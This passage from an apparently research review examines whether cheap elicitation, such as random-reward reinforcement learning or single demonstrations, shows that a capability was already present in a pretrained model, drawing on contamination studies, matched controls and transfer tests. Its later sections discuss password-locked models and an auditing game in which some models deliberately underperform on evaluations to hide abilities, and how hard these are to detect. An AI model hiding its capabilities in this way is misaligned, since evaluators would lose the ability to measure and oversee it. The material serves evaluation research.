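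Random layers were of little use for arbitrary facts. In another experiment, networks of width 128 had to memorise a random number for each pair of numbers. A fully trained network learned 80.5% of them, while one with random layers learned 4.5%. The network with random layers also stored less information per trained parameter, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88. Success with little effort is therefore better evidence that the capability was already there when the task requires many specific facts than when it requires a regular procedure.

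### Random rewards and Qwen's mathematics

An intervention that contains no information about the right answers can't teach them, so it should avoid the problem. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, seemed to have found one. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning. Rewards for correct answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, random rewards by 21.4, rewards for wrong answers by 24.1 and rewards for format alone by 13.8.

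According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

The ICML version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far one update can change the probability of an output. If the limit is 20%, an output with a probability of 90% can't reach the upper limit of 108%, but it can fall to the lower limit of 72%. Clipping then restrains only the updates that make this output less likely, so random rewards tend to strengthen what the model already does most often. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a toy problem with two equally good choices. The same training algorithm came to favour the choice that was more likely at the start, while a simpler algorithm didn't.

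Strengthening a habit improves a model's mathematics only if the habit is a good one. Qwen's habit was reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of clipping, arguing that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains and that random rewards also help some other sufficiently strong models. *Checking the Checkers* regards the question as open.

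The size of the gain is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and the one-problem experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues. In most of them, the scores before training were well below those in Qwen's own releases or in standard tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the starting model does when tested properly. Shao and colleagues themselves report, in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that one odd prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt without any training, nearly as much as random rewards did. If a change of prompt is enough, the model could already score higher, and the training mostly made up for a poor starting prompt.

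Low effort may have correctly revealed something already in the network, but it may have been memory of the test rather than mathematical ability. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly from that portion alone, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On problems published after Qwen's release, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. They conclude that the test was in Qwen's pre-training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers.

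*Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that researchers have found this contamination only in test sets, and that the paper's own training data isn't among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This doesn't address scores on MATH-500, one of the contaminated tests. To avoid contamination, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions at random. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these expressions, random rewards made training unstable without reliable gains, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

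Memorized test problems can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new problems in the style of GSM8K and trained saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on them. For one version, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, but four of those runs produced most of the gain. Across twelve versions from the later part of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. This variation may be why earlier experiments with OLMo-2 found so little effect.

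### A matched model without the capability

The most direct way to test whether low effort reflects an existing capability is to give the same intervention to a similar model that lacks the capability. Mao and colleagues' main experiment comes close to this, because their saved versions of OLMo-2 have the same design and size and differ only in how long they had trained. Each version got 500 steps of reinforcement learning. With correct rewards, the version that had trained on 34 billion tokens gained 0.4 points on average, while the version that had trained on 3,896 billion gained 79.5 points, from a start of 2.5%. Two versions that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs, so no one could have predicted the difference from their starting scores.

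The late version's success is strong evidence that pre-training had given it something the task needs. That success doesn't show that the model had learned school mathematics, because the early version also lacked nearly everything else, probably including much of the ability to understand the questions. A good control should lack only the capability under test. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues come closer to this, as do those of Shilov and colleagues, who needed 85 million tokens to teach missing biology and 13 million to restore suppressed biology. With a budget of 30 million tokens, only the model with suppressed knowledge would have reached the target, but with 100 million both would have, so success would not have shown that the knowledge was already there.

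The way the control was made has to ensure that it lacks the capability, because a password-locked model, which has the capability, could also score low. The control also needs its own search for good training settings, as the learning-rate dispute showed, and the same absolute target as the model being tested. If each model only has to recover 90% of its own gap, a control that can barely improve may pass.

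Even with the same settings, the two models may not get the same training. In reinforcement learning each model learns from its own attempts, and a better model writes better ones. Mao and colleagues separated the effect of the model from the effect of the attempts. They recorded attempts together with random rewards, then trained two versions of OLMo-2 on identical records, 16 times each. On attempts by the less trained version, that version gained 0.6 points on average and the more trained one gained 4.5. On attempts by the more trained version, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively. Because both versions trained on the same records, the difference in their gains came from the networks.

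Mao and colleagues suggest that random rewards could replace the matched model altogether. They prove that if each reward is drawn independently of the attempt, it carries no information about whether the attempt is right:

I(reward; correctness | input, training history) = 0

Any improvement must then come from the network and its inputs, much as in Shrivastava and colleagues' experiment with random labels. One has to average over all runs, because choosing the most accurate run would use the correct answers again.

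This test misses a lot. The version of OLMo-2 that gained 79.5 points from correct rewards gained only 4.3 from random ones. The inputs can also matter. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best run's score on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the training may only have taught the model a more reliable way of producing answers it could already reach.

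Nobody is likely to pre-train a second frontier model just as a control. Evaluators can use earlier saved versions of the model, but these lack too much besides the capability being tested. They can also use smaller models trained on filtered data, but these may need more effort because they are small. Measurements of P(success | absent) will therefore usually come from a model that only roughly resembles the one in question.

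### Improvement on untrained tasks

Researchers can partly make up for the lack of a control by testing for transfer, which is improvement on a task that the examples could not have taught. O'Brien and colleagues did this with encyclopedia articles.

Password-locked models often pass this kind of test. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics, or one level of difficulty, restored performance on the others just as well as demonstrations from all of them. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked programming and mathematics in the same model, training on one also restored the other, even when each had a different password. On MMLU, the transfer varied by subject. Demonstrations from a task they had never locked weren't very effective at restoring performance.

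In the auditing game, transfer between tests did not separate hiding models from honest ones. The hiding model that underperformed on many tests improved on nearly all of them after one demonstration from almost any of them. Oak, which hid its ability on a single test, hardly improved on that test without training on it. The honest reference model gained 10 points on the reasoning problems after one programming demonstration, the same as after one demonstration of those problems.

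This result weakens inferences about prior capability less than it weakened the second team's attempts to catch hiding models. A single programming solution can hardly teach a model to solve unrelated reasoning problems, so the honest model probably had some unused ability. But in Oak's case the capability was there and training on other tasks didn't bring it out, so a lack of transfer is weak evidence that a capability is absent.

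Transfer also requires a second task that is different from the first. New mathematics questions in the same format test whether the model has learned the format as much as whether it already knew the mathematics. The best second task shares neither the format nor the missing knowledge with the examples, though even a model with the capability may then fail to improve on it.

### Tasks too simple to be evidence

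In some tasks, the intervention contains a complete solution. Taylor and colleagues found that one demonstration raised most of their models to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves it had seen. The player who starts chooses from nine squares, then from seven, five, three and one, which gives 945 possible sequences. Specifying one of them takes about 10 bits, all of which are in a single demonstration. Training on tic-tac-toe brought no significant improvement on the other tests.

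The same comparison works for adapters and prompts. If the adapter or prompt can hold everything that a model without the capability would need, success doesn't show that the model already had the capability. Even four trained numbers could hold enough for balancing a pendulum.

An easy first check is to train an untrained network in the same way. If it reaches the target, the task is too easy to show anything about pre-training, as with the digits. If it fails, the pre-trained network may still have lacked the capability and succeeded by using general machinery, as GPT-2 seems to have done with images. Testing how much that machinery can do on its own requires a pre-trained network that lacks the capability.
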